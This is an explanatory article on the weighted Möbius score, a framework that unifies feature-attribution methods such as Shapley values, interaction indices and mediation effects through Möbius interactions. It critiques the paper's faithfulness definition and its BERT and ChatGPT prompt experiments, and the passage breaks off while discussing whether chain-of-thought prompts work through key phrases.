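# The weighted Möbius score: Yifan Jiang and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's framework for feature attribution

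## What is feature attribution, and what problem did the paper set out to solve?

The weighted Möbius score is a formula for feature attribution, the practice of scoring how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Yifan Jiang and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld of the University of Washington proposed it in May 2023. Dozens of attribution methods existed by then, and they often gave different results for the same model. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld wanted one expression that would cover many of these methods, so that anyone comparing two of them could see exactly where they differ.

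Suppose a neural network reads a film review and returns a number, above zero for a favourable review and below zero for a hostile one. A person cannot tell from the millions of numbers inside the network why the review got its score. Researchers can still treat the network as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. The parts of an input are called features, such as the words or sentences in a review, the pixels in a photograph, or the entries on a loan form. An attribution method takes a single input and gives each feature a score. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) put it in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the user wants to know "which features mattered, and by how much".

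The scores are local, meaning they apply only to this review and inputs close to it. The word "slow" might lower the model's score for a review of a thriller but not for a review of a nature documentary.

### Taking a feature away

An obvious way to find out how a word affected a model's output is to remove it and run the model again. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that work this way, including several of the most popular. They showed that three choices specify each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements.

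Removing a feature is difficult because most models cannot accept an input with features missing. An image classifier, for example, needs a number for every pixel. So researchers replace the unwanted feature with something they hope carries no information, and they call the input with every feature replaced the baseline. A feature's contribution is always relative to that baseline. A method called Occlusion replaces removed features with zeros. LIME, another widely used method, fills the gaps in images with a default value such as grey. Other methods run the model on many substitute values drawn from real data and average the results.

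None of these baselines is neutral. For example, if a pricing model adds $2,000 for every square metre of floor space, the floor space of an 80-square-metre flat contributes +$160,000 against a baseline of zero. Against the average flat, say 100 square metres, it contributes −$40,000. Both numbers are correct, because the first compares the flat with one that has no floor space and the second compares it with the average flat.

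The same thing happens with trained models. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) kept the scoring rule fixed and varied only the removal method. Two removal methods based on a similar idea produced markedly different results. One gave the feature "grade" a high score, while the other scored square footage higher. Sarpong and Commey cite a more drastic case from work by Sturmfels and colleagues on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input. Switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of the score for most features. Sarpong and Commey do not consider this a defect, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. They object only when researchers fail to report the baseline, or present scores that depend on it as the one true attribution. That seems right, though readers then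 have to know which question a given baseline corresponds to.

The choice is even more awkward for text. In an example from *TabSHAP* (2026), deleting the character "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", so the model responds to an age of zero instead of a missing age. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) compared removing a word by replacing it with zeros and by averaging over plausible substitute words. In the examples it presents, zeroing gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to", but averaging did not.

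Many researchers use a special placeholder token instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes this as standard for text and free of the artefacts that zeros introduce. The 2020 paper raises some doubt about this, since it tested a token that stands for unknown words and concluded that any fixed replacement causes problems. However, it did not test the placeholder used throughout the training of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A model trained this way plausibly treats the placeholder as a blank, but one trained without it may treat it as an unfamiliar word.

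### Three answers for "not bad"

Even when everyone agrees on how to remove a word, a second difficulty remains, and this is the one that the weighted Möbius score addresses. Words act together. Here is an invented example, with invented numbers, for a sentiment model that reads the phrase "not bad":

| Words present | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" alone | −0.2 |
| "bad" alone | −0.6 |
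| "not bad" | +0.5 |

The words "not" and "bad" each lower the score separately, and those effects add up to −0.8, but their joint effect is +0.5. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the effects of smaller sets of features do not account for. Any method that gives one number to each word must either include the interaction in those numbers or leave it out.

If a researcher starts from the baseline and adds one word, "not" scores −0.2 and "bad" scores −0.6. If the researcher instead starts from the full phrase and removes one word, the results are different. Removing "not" lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.6, so "not" contributes 1.1. Removing "bad" lowers it to −0.2, so "bad" contributes 0.7.

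A compromise between the two comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who work together might share what they earn. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff function $v$, which gives the amount that each possible group of players would earn by itself. Covert and colleagues compare the players to employees and the payoff to the profit that a particular group of them makes by working together. For attribution, the players are the features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, minus its output on the baseline. In the example the baseline output is 0, so the numbers in the table are already payoffs, and attribution means deciding how much of the 0.5 to assign to each word.

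Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published an answer in 1953. Let the players arrive one at a time and pay each of them the change in payoff that their arrival brings. Do this for every possible order of arrival, then average. With two words there are only two orders:

- "not" arrives first, and the score moves from 0 to −0.2. Then "bad" arrives, and the score rises to +0.5. This order pays "not" −0.2 and "bad" 0.7.
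- "bad" arrives first, and the score moves from 0 to −0.6. Then "not" arrives, and the score rises to +0.5. This order pays "bad" −0.6 and "not" 1.1.

The Shapley value of "not" is therefore (−0.2 + 1.1) / 2 = 0.45, and the Shapley value of "bad" is (0.7 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.05. For a set $D$ of $d$ features, the general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

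The bracket on the right is the change from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The factors in front of it give each change the weight it would have in an average over all orders of adding the features.

| Rule | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one word to the baseline | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Remove one word from the phrase | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

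All three rows use the same model, phrase and way of removing words. Yet "bad" has a large negative effect in the top row, a large positive effect in the middle row, and almost no effect in the bottom row.

The usual argument for preferring the Shapley value rests on axioms, which are properties a fair division should have. For instance, two players who contribute equally to every group should get equal shares, and a player who never changes anything should get nothing. Covert and colleagues point out that adding one feature and removing one feature satisfy these conditions too. Unlike them, the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, the property that all scores add up to the full output minus the baseline output. In the table, only the Shapley values add up to this difference, 0.5.

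Efficiency is a good property for dividing a fixed sum of money, but it is less clear that an explanation needs it. The middle row shows that the score falls by 0.7 if "bad" is removed from the phrase, and the top row shows how the model scores "bad" in isolation. The Shapley value of 0.05 for "bad" describes neither situation, because it averages two large effects with opposite signs. It also takes more computation. Adding or removing single features takes about one extra run of the model per feature, whereas an exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of features, which means more than a million runs for a twenty-word review.

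All three rules are also limited because they score words one at a time. You can't tell from the scores 0.45 and 0.05 that both words are negative on their own. A natural remedy is to give the pair "not bad" its own score, and by 2020 several research groups had proposed ways to score pairs and larger sets.

### The paper's diagnosis

These interaction methods disagreed with one another, as earlier attribution methods had. Jiang (2023), in the master's thesis *The Weighted Möbius Score*, which shares its title and most of its content with the paper, gives three reasons why it was hard to choose among them. The methods rest on different assumptions, so their scores are often not directly comparable. Empirical comparisons conflict, and the best method may depend on the task and the model. Real tasks also often have no true attributions to check the scores against.

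Later work supports the complaint about conflicting comparisons, at least for scores of single features. A common way to test a method is to delete features in order of their scores and see how quickly the model's output drops. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, which method does best on this test depends on how features are deleted. If deleting a feature sets it to zero, the output changes by the feature's value times its weight, so methods that rank features by that product do best. If deleting a feature adds random noise to it, the feature's value no longer matters, and methods that rank features by weight alone do best.

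Sarpong and Commey report that the problem persisted in 2026. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the methods rank the features in the same order. They add that much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities. Jiang's view is similar, and the "not bad" table is a small example of it.

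Researchers can partly work around the lack of true attributions. They can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always goes with a positive label, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. Sarpong and Commey recommend this kind of test for text. It works because the experimenters know what the model relies on, which they do not know for a model that somebody else trained on ordinary text. Asking people to mark the important words is no substitute, since a model can reach the right label using words that no person would pick.

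Jiang responded by looking for common structure. In the thesis, Jiang takes the removal method as given, refers readers to Covert and colleagues for a review of the options, and does not address the dispute over baselines. Jiang tries to organize the last of Covert and colleagues' three choices, which is how to turn many measurements into a score.

### Where the work came from

The question had already come up in the group's earlier research. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models distinguish two types of predicate. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether Mia pushed one alone. The researchers built 328 sentence pairs around this contrast and swapped predicates of one type for the other. Five of the six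 models shifted their predictions in the expected direction.

To find out which neurons carried the shift, Ban and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They faced the same choice as in the "not bad" example. Vig and colleagues, who brought the technique to language models in 2020, had measured the pure indirect effect, which is the effect of changing a single component while everything else stays as it was. This is like adding one word to the baseline. Ban and colleagues instead measured the total indirect effect by leaving the whole change in place and resetting a single component, which is like removing one word from the full phrase. They preferred this definition because, on their log-odds scale, the effect through the component and the effect around it then add up to the total effect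 even when there are interactions. With the pure indirect effect, this is guaranteed only for linear models. They suggested that future work compare alternative definitions empirically.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's paper extends that theme well beyond mediation analysis. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 16 May 2023, and the university issued Jiang's thesis on 14 August. Steinert-Threlkeld supervised the thesis, and the other committee member was Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues.

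The paper claims three contributions:

1. A unified framework for local attribution, which uses linear algebra, needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and covers single features as well as interactions. Its building block is the Möbius score, which isolates the interaction of exactly one set of features.
2. A theoretical analysis that connects feature attribution with cooperative game theory and causal mediation analysis.
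3. A demonstration on two language tasks: sentiment analysis with a version of BERT, and prompt engineering with ChatGPT, where the features are the sentences and phrases of a worked example in the prompt.

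## How does the score work, and which attribution methods does it reproduce?

The framework uses the model's outputs on inputs with some features removed to measure the effect of each set of features without the rest. It then isolates the interaction specific to each set and uses weights to distribute credit for those interactions. Most of the methods the paper covers differ only in their weights.

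### From outputs to interactions

Let $D$ be the set of all features and $S$ any subset of it. The feature isolation score of $S$ is the payoff $v(S)$ under another name:

$$A_f(S) = f(x_S) - f(x_\varnothing)$$

Here $x_S$ is the input $x$ with everything outside $S$ removed, and $x_\varnothing$ is the baseline. In the "not bad" example, the isolation scores were −0.2 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and 0.5 for the pair.

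The 0.5 mixes what each word does alone with what the two do only together. To separate them, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld define the Möbius score, written $m(S)$ here. It is 0 for the empty set, and for any other set it is the isolation score minus the Möbius scores of all smaller sets inside $S$:

$$m(S) = A_f(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T)$$

The only smaller set inside a single word is the empty one, so "not" keeps −0.2 and "bad" keeps −0.6. The pair gets 0.5 − (−0.2) − (−0.6) = 1.3, which means the phrase scores 1.3 higher than the sum of its two words' effects.

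An equivalent formula goes straight from isolation scores to Möbius scores:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} A_f(T)$$

The signs alternate with the size of $T$. For three features, the formula takes the isolation score of all three together, subtracts the scores of the three pairs, and adds back the scores of the three single features. It adds these back because each feature belongs to two pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its individual effect twice instead of once.

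Moving the sum in the recursive formula to the other side gives

$$A_f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

When $S$ is the full set $D$, the left side is the full output minus the baseline output. The Möbius scores therefore add up to that difference, which is the efficiency property. In the example, the scores add up to −0.2 − 0.6 + 1.3 = 0.5.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld illustrate the score with a model whose formula is known:

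$$y = p + (q_1 x_1 + q_2 x_1^2) + (r_1 x_2 + r_2 x_2^2) + u\, x_1 x_2$$

If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the baseline output is $p$, and each Möbius score recovers the matching terms:

- $m(\{1\}) = q_1 x_1 + q_2 x_1^2$
- $m(\{2\}) = r_1 x_2 + r_2 x_2^2$
- $m(\{1,2\}) = u\, x_1 x_2$

They call this property identifiability. It extends to Taylor polynomials around a baseline of zero, where the Möbius score of a set is the sum of the terms that contain exactly the features in that set.

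The match depends on the zero baseline, which Jiang assumes explicitly in the thesis but which is missing from the preprint's version of the example. Interaction scores depend on the baseline, just as single-feature scores do. Take the model $y = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$. With a baseline of zeros, the pair gets all 12 points and each single feature gets nothing. With a baseline of ones, the first feature gets 2, the second gets 3 and the pair gets 6, so single features get 5 of the 11 points even though the model is still a pure product.

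### Sharing out the interactions

The weighted Möbius score of a set $S$ is

$$A_w(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq D} w(S,T)\, m(T)$$

The weight $w(S,T)$ is the fraction or multiple of $T$'s Möbius score that goes to $S$.

Applying an existing method to unanimity games gives its weights. In the unanimity game for $T$, the payoff is 1 if all the features in $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Möbius score in this game is the 1 for $T$, so the method's score for $S$ must be $w(S,T)$. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that every payoff function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by the Möbius score of its feature set. If a method is linear, meaning that adding or scaling payoffs adds or scales its scores in the same way, its results on unanimity games determine all its other results. The framework can therefore express any linear method that works from these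 payoffs.

For example, in a unanimity game the members of $T$ are interchangeable and the other features contribute nothing, so the Shapley value must give each member $1/|T|$.

The table below lists the weights for eight methods. The pure indirect effect (PIE), total indirect effect (TIE) and mediated interaction effect (MI) come from causal mediation analysis. ArchAttribute, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu's *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), scores groups of features. The letters $s$ and $t$ stand for the number of features in $S$ and $T$, and $k$ is a set size that the user chooses. All weights not listed are zero.

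| Method | Sets it scores | $w(S,T)$ | Who gets the interaction of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius score | any size | 1 if $S = T$ | only $T$ itself |
| Shapley value | $s = 1$ | $1/t$ if $S \subseteq T$ | the features in $T$, in equal shares |
| Shapley interaction index | $s \le k$ | $1/(t-s+1)$ if $S \subseteq T$ | $S$ counts as one player and takes an equal share alongside each other feature in $T$ |
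| Shapley-Taylor index, below top size | $s < k$ | 1 if $S = T$ | only $T$ itself |
| Shapley-Taylor index, top size | $s = k$ | $1/\binom{t}{k}$ if $S \subseteq T$ | all sets of size $k$ inside $T$, in equal shares |
| PIE | $s = 1$ | 1 if $S = T$ | nobody, if $T$ has two or more features |
| TIE | $s = 1$ | 1 if $S \subseteq T$ | every feature in $T$, each in full |
| MI | $s = 2$ or $3$; any size in the paper's extension | 1 if $S = T$ | only $T$ itself |
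| ArchAttribute | $s = k$ | 1 if $T \subseteq S$ | every scored set that contains all of $T$, each in full |

The preprint's summary table gives the top-size Shapley-Taylor weight as $1/|T|$. This must be a misprint, since the running text, the thesis and the original derivation in Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal's *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) all give $1/\binom{|T|}{k}$. With $k = 2$, the misprinted weight would give the pair "not bad" only half of its own interaction.

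The weights reproduce the three sets of word scores from the "not bad" example:

- The Shapley value gives each word half of the interaction, so "not" gets −0.2 + 0.65 = 0.45 and "bad" gets −0.6 + 0.65 = 0.05.
- PIE leaves the interaction out, so the words keep −0.2 and −0.6.
- TIE gives the whole interaction to both words, so "not" gets −0.2 + 1.3 = 1.1 and "bad" gets −0.6 + 1.3 = 0.7.

The three methods use the same value for each word's effect alone and differ only in how they count the interaction of 1.3. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.5, because PIE omits the interaction and TIE counts it twice. In a longer text, TIE would count an interaction among five words five times.

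The two Shapley-based interaction indices give the pair "not bad" the same score, 1.3, so it takes at least three features to tell them apart. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a model with three features that each add 1, plus an extra $c$ when all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index with $k = 2$ gives each of the three pairs $c/3$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, because it treats the pair as one player that splits $c$ with the remaining feature. The three pairs therefore receive $3c/2$ in total, which is more than $c$.

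Their other example is a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it unexpected that the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, since two features are enough for a majority. The Möbius scores explain the zero. Each single feature has a score of 0 and each pair has a score of 1. The three pairs add up to 3, but the full output is only 1, so the set of all three has a score of −2. The Shapley interaction index for each pair is the pair's own score of 1 plus half of −2, which is 0. The Shapley-Taylor index adds only a third of −2, which leaves 1/3. The example shows that the framework is useful, though the −2 is itself hard to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "a non-intuitive number" when the Shapley interaction index produces it, and the Möbius score for the three features is also −2.

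ArchAttribute raises a more basic disagreement about what a score for a pair should mean. It is identical to the feature isolation score, so it gives "not bad" 0.5 instead of 1.3. Tsang and colleagues argue for this with the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". If "bad" and "awful" each score −1 alone and −1.2 together (these numbers are invented), the Möbius score of the pair is +0.8, because the second word adds little to the first. Tsang and colleagues object that a positive score for two hostile words makes no sense to a reader, and ArchAttribute gives −1.2. They are right if the reader wants to know the sentiment of the pair, but the Möbius score correctly shows whether the words reinforce each other, so anyone who publishes such scores needs to label which of the two they measure.

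ArchAttribute's scores add up to the total only if the user divides the features into groups that do not overlap or interact with one another. Tsang and colleagues therefore merge overlapping interactions into larger groups before scoring them.

### The link to causal mediation analysis

In causal mediation analysis, researchers call the intermediate variables mediators: a treatment changes them, and they in turn change an outcome. Taguri, Featherstone and Cheng (2018), in *Causal mediation analysis with multiple causally non-ordered mediators*, give an example from dentistry. The treatment combined an antibacterial mouth rinse with fluoride, the mediators were the levels of bacteria and fluoride in the patients' saliva, and the outcome was new tooth damage over two years. They analysed 101 patients and estimated a total effect of −0.788 damaged tooth surfaces. They split it as follows:

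| Route | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| through bacteria alone | −0.373 |
| through fluoride alone | −0.022 |
| through the interaction of the two mediators | −0.095 |
| through neither (the direct effect) | −0.298 |

The confidence intervals all included zero, so the numbers provide little evidence about teeth, but they illustrate the method. Taguri and colleagues call the interaction in the third row the mediated interaction.

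Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld describe feature attribution in terms of mediation analysis. The treatment is the switch from the baseline to the full input, the mediators are the features, and the outcome is the model's output. They assume that the whole effect passes through the features, so there is no direct effect. Jiang acknowledges in the thesis that this departs from the standard approach but considers it reasonable because an input consists of its features. I think that holds as long as the features cover everything that differs between the baseline and the input.

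The assumption matters because researchers define these effects in several ways. With a single mediator, PIE and TIE differ by an interaction between the mediator and the treatment itself. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) splits the total effect into ten parts, most of which involve the treatment acting directly or interacting with a mediator. It also measures the interaction between the two mediators with the treatment off, whereas Taguri and colleagues measure it with the treatment on. If the treatment acts only through the mediators, that difference disappears and seven of the ten parts become zero. The other three are one effect for each mediator and one interaction, which are the −0.2, −0.6 and 1.3 of "not bad".

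Existing definitions of MI stopped at two or three mediators. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld extend it to any set $S$ of mediators:

$$\mathrm{MI}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} \big( Y(T) - Y(\varnothing) \big)$$

Here $Y(T)$ is the outcome when only the mediators in $T$ take their treated values. For feature attribution, that is the output with only the features in $T$ present. (The preprint at one point says these features are removed, but its formula removes the others, and the results follow only if the others are removed.) The bracketed expression is then the feature isolation score, so MI is the Möbius score.

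The formula for TIE follows in two steps. TIE is the change in output when feature $i$ alone is removed from the full input. Each of the two outputs is a sum of Möbius scores plus the baseline output, which cancels:

$$\mathrm{TIE}(i) = A_f(D) - A_f(D \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \subseteq D} m(T) - \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} m(T) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)$$

Every set without $i$ appears in both sums and drops out. Only the sets that contain $i$ remain, each with a weight of 1.

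### Methods that do not fit

Tsang and colleagues pair ArchAttribute with a detector called ArchDetect, which looks for pairs of features that interact. It measures how much the presence of one feature changes the effect of the other, once in the full input and once in the baseline. It then squares both results and averages them. In terms of Möbius scores,

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{2h_i^2h_j^2}\left[\Big(\sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} m(T)\Big)^2 + m(\{i,j\})^2\right]$$

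where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the distances of the two features from their baseline values. Tsang and colleagues set both to 1 for text and images. For "not bad" the result is 1.69, the square of 1.3. If every output of the model doubled, the Möbius scores would double too, but ArchDetect's score would quadruple. No fixed set of weights can do that, and Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld accept that ArchDetect falls outside the weighted sum.

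They also leave out gradient-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients, because these need suitable derivatives, which some common models lack. For example, Tsang and colleagues note that Integrated Hessians, a related method for pairs of features, does not apply to functions built from ReLU, a standard neural network component whose graph consists of two straight lines.

Even for smooth models, fixed weights on Möbius scores cannot always reproduce Integrated Gradients, because the method also depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. For example, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ both return 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so their Möbius scores are identical. But Integrated Gradients gives the features 1/2 each in the first model, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second.

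### How much does "faithful" rule out?

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call a weight function faithful if $w(S,T) = 0$ whenever $S$ and $T$ have no feature in common. An attribution method is faithful if some faithful weight function reproduces it. The idea is that a feature should get no credit for an interaction it isn't part of. All the methods in the table of weights are faithful.

Unfortunately, almost everything else passes too. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows directly from the definitions. Take any attribution $A$ at all, with the one restriction that it gives the empty set zero, and suppose that the Möbius score of the full set $D$ is not zero. Now choose the weights

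$$w(S,D) = \frac{A(S)}{m(D)}, \qquad w(S,T) = 0 \text{ for every other } T$$

The weighted sum for $S$ has only one term left, $\frac{A(S)}{m(D)} \cdot m(D)$, which equals $A(S)$. The weights are also faithful, because every non-empty set shares a feature with $D$. For example, suppose someone arbitrarily gives "not" a score of 100 and "bad" a score of −7. Weights of 100/1.3 and −7/1.3 reproduce those scores, so even this attribution counts as faithful. The same method also reproduces ArchDetect and Integrated Gradients.

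If $m(D)$ is zero, the argument still works for any set $S$ that overlaps with some $T$ whose Möbius score is not zero. The definition then excludes only attributions that give credit to the empty set or to features that never affect the output. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld correctly describe the faithful methods as a subspace of all possible attributions, but when $m(D)$ is not zero, this subspace has $2^d - 1$ of the $2^d$ dimensions.

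The remedy is to fix the weights in advance, independently of the model and the input. The table's weights all meet this requirement, since they depend only on the sets and on $k$. The condition then excludes rules such as dividing the total equally among all the words in a sentence, because "the" would get a share of the interaction between "not" and "bad". For single features, the condition becomes the familiar axiom that a player who never changes anything should get nothing.

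Even with fixed weights, this requirement is weaker than the word "faithful" suggests. Tsai and colleagues call a method faithful if its scores approximate the model's payoffs as closely as possible across all subsets of features. TIE meets Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's requirement but approximates the payoffs poorly. It scores "not" at 1.1 and "bad" at 0.7, which implies a payoff of 0.7 for "bad" alone and 1.8 for "not bad", but the actual payoffs are −0.6 and 0.5.

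## What did the experiments on language models find, and do the conclusions follow?

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld tested the framework on two language models, a sentiment classifier and ChatGPT. Nearly all the numbers in their tables are correct, but several of their conclusions don't follow from them. The most interesting conclusion is that some prompts work because of key phrases rather than step-by-step reasoning, but the experiment did not provide the evidence needed to support it.

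### Word interactions inside BERT

The classifier was BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT already trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld drew 100 sentences at random from the validation set of SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. They measured the output as log odds, which are above zero when the model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative".

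BERT stores a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden representation, and every layer updates these lists using the other words. The framework can therefore treat the representations at any one layer as the features. To compute PIE and pairwise MI, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld started from the baseline run and swapped in the representations of single words and pairs of words from the full sentence. Neither the preprint nor the thesis specifies the baseline for this experiment, although the scores depend heavily on it. Readers have to look for it in the scripts, published as *Code for The Weighted Möbius Score*.

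In "This movie was not bad", an example sentence that does not come from SST-2, "not" and "bad" each have a negative PIE, but their interaction is strongly positive. In "The wild thornberrys movie is a jolly surprise", "jolly" and "surprise" each have a positive PIE, but their interaction is negative. This is saturation, where the second word adds little to the first, as with "bad" and "awful" in the hostile review.

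Across the 100 sentences, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld calculated what share of the total size of all effects came from MI and what share came from PIE. MI's share was high in the lower layers, fell from layer 12 onwards and reached zero at layer 24. They concluded that lower layers are more sensitive to word interactions and that higher layers focus on individual words.

The zero at layer 24 would appear in any classifier built this way, even an untrained one. BERT adds a CLS token to the start of each sentence, and the classifier uses only that token's final representation. Suppose swapping in the CLS representation at layer 24 changes the log odds by $c$. Swapping in any other token's representation at that layer changes nothing, because the classifier never uses it. Swapping in both also changes the log odds by $c$, so their interaction is $c - c - 0 = 0$. The paper presents the concentration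 of last-layer effects in CLS as an observation, but the same reasoning explains it.

The gradual decline before layer 24 is a real finding, since the architecture would also allow strong interactions up to layer 23 and then a sudden drop. The rise in PIE adds little because the two shares come from the same total. When one falls, the other has to rise, apart from small effects that the paper's thresholds exclude.

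The claim that higher layers focus on individual words is also doubtful. By layer 12, the representation of "bad" may already contain the information that "not" came before it. Swapping in that representation alone would then bring in the meaning of "not bad", and PIE would count this as the effect of a single word. Jiang similarly suspects in the thesis that the model has already built the word interactions into the representations of tokens such as CLS. If so, the decline in MI shows where BERT finishes combining words, and the later layers still depend on the combinations.

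### Removing sentences from a prompt

The second experiment is about chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model worked examples with the reasoning written out. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced both the technique and the task that Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld chose. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Waldo Schmidt" should give "ot".

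Their prompt contained one worked example, for "Bill Gates", with three sentences of reasoning:

1. The last letter of "Bill" is "l".
2. The last letter of "Gates" is "s".
3. Concatenating them is "ls".

They removed these three sentences in every combination, which made eight versions of the prompt, all with the example question and its final line, "The answer is ls". They ran each version on 100 names with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right letters. Without the three sentences, the model failed on 77 names, and the published scores are averages over those 77.

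Since the model initially fails on all 77, the isolation score of a set of sentences is the fraction of failures that the set fixes. The second column of the table below contains counts calculated by multiplying the ArchAttribute scores by 77. The other columns contain the published scores. A dash means that the method does not score sets of that size, where the paper prints 0.000.

| Sentences kept | Failures fixed, of 77 | ArchAttribute | Möbius | Shapley value | Shapley interaction index | TIE |
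|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 76 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 44 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.000 |
| 1 and 2 | 77 | 1.000 | −0.987 | – | −0.708 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 77 | 1.000 | −0.571 | – | −0.292 | – |
| 2 and 3 | 77 | 1.000 | −0.558 | – | −0.279 | – |
| all three | 77 | 1.000 | 0.558 | – | 0.558 | – |

The counts are easier to read than the scores. Sentence 1 alone fixes all 77 failures, sentence 2 fixes 76, and sentence 3 fixes 44. Any two sentences together fix all 77.

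As counts, the Möbius scores are 77, 76 and 44 for the single sentences, −76, −44 and −43 for the pairs, and 43 for all three together. The Shapley value and TIE of sentence 1 use the same four of these numbers with different weights:

$$\text{Shapley}(1) = 77 - \frac{76}{2} - \frac{44}{2} + \frac{43}{3} \approx 31.3$$

$$\text{TIE}(1) = 77 - 76 - 44 + 43 = 0$$

Dividing by 77 gives the published 0.407 and 0.000.

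### Checking the paper's readings

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call TIE "entirely uninformative" here because it credits every interaction in full to each sentence involved, but its zeros show that removing any one sentence from the full prompt does not change the result, since the other two are enough. That would be useful to anyone who wants to shorten the prompt. The Shapley value of 0.407 does not show that sentence 1 can be removed. However, a reader might take TIE's three zeros to mean that all three sentences could be removed at once, which would bring back all 77 failures.

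Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld correctly interpret the pairs' negative scores as saturation, but the scoring scale forces these scores to be negative. No set of sentences can fix more than 100% of the failures, and sentences 1 and 2 fix 100% and 98.7% by themselves. Their interaction therefore cannot be higher than 1 − 1 − 0.987 = −0.987, the published score. The other two pairs are also at their maximum. The log odds in the BERT experiment had no such ceiling, so the negative score for "jolly" and "surprise" is more informative about the model.

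Sentences 1 and 2 have similar Shapley values because they fix almost the same number of failures, alone and in every combination. The paper attributes the similarity to the equal sharing of interactions. This explanation is also flawed, because sentence 3's interactions are shared equally too, yet its Shapley value is less than half as large.

The text misstates one comparison. It says that the Shapley interaction index gives nearly equal scores to the pair of sentences 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3, but those scores are −0.708 and −0.279. The nearly equal scores are −0.292, for sentences 1 and 3, and −0.279, for sentences 2 and 3. The thesis repeats the mistake.

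Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld then divided sentence 1 into three phrases and repeated the procedure without sentences 2 and 3. This time the model failed on 76 names at the start, a difference they put down to randomness in its replies. The counts are again recalculated:

| Phrases kept | Failures fixed, of 76 |
|---|---|
| The last letter | 46 |
| of "Bill" | 65 |
| is "l" | 76 |
| The last letter / of "Bill" | 68 |
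| The last letter / is "l" | 75 |
| of "Bill" / is "l" | 75 |
| all three | 75 |

The published TIE is 0.000 for every phrase, but this must be an error for the verb phrase, *is "l"*. The full sentence fixes 75 failures, and the sentence without its verb phrase fixes 68. The TIE is therefore 7/76, or about 0.092, and the paper's Möbius scores give the same result apart from rounding. So TIE does distinguish between the phrases, because only removing the verb phrase reduces the number of failures fixed.

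Differences of one or two failures mean little in either table. With the same prompt, Sentence 1 fixed 77 of 77 in the first run and 75 of 76 in the second. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld warn that the results may not be replicable, since OpenAI does not publish the model.

### Do key phrases explain why the prompts work?

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest, based on the phrase scores, that chain-of-thought prompts may work by emphasising key phrases rather than by guiding the model through the reasoning. Jiang goes further in the thesis, saying that the phrases influence the prediction "irrespective of order or logical structure".

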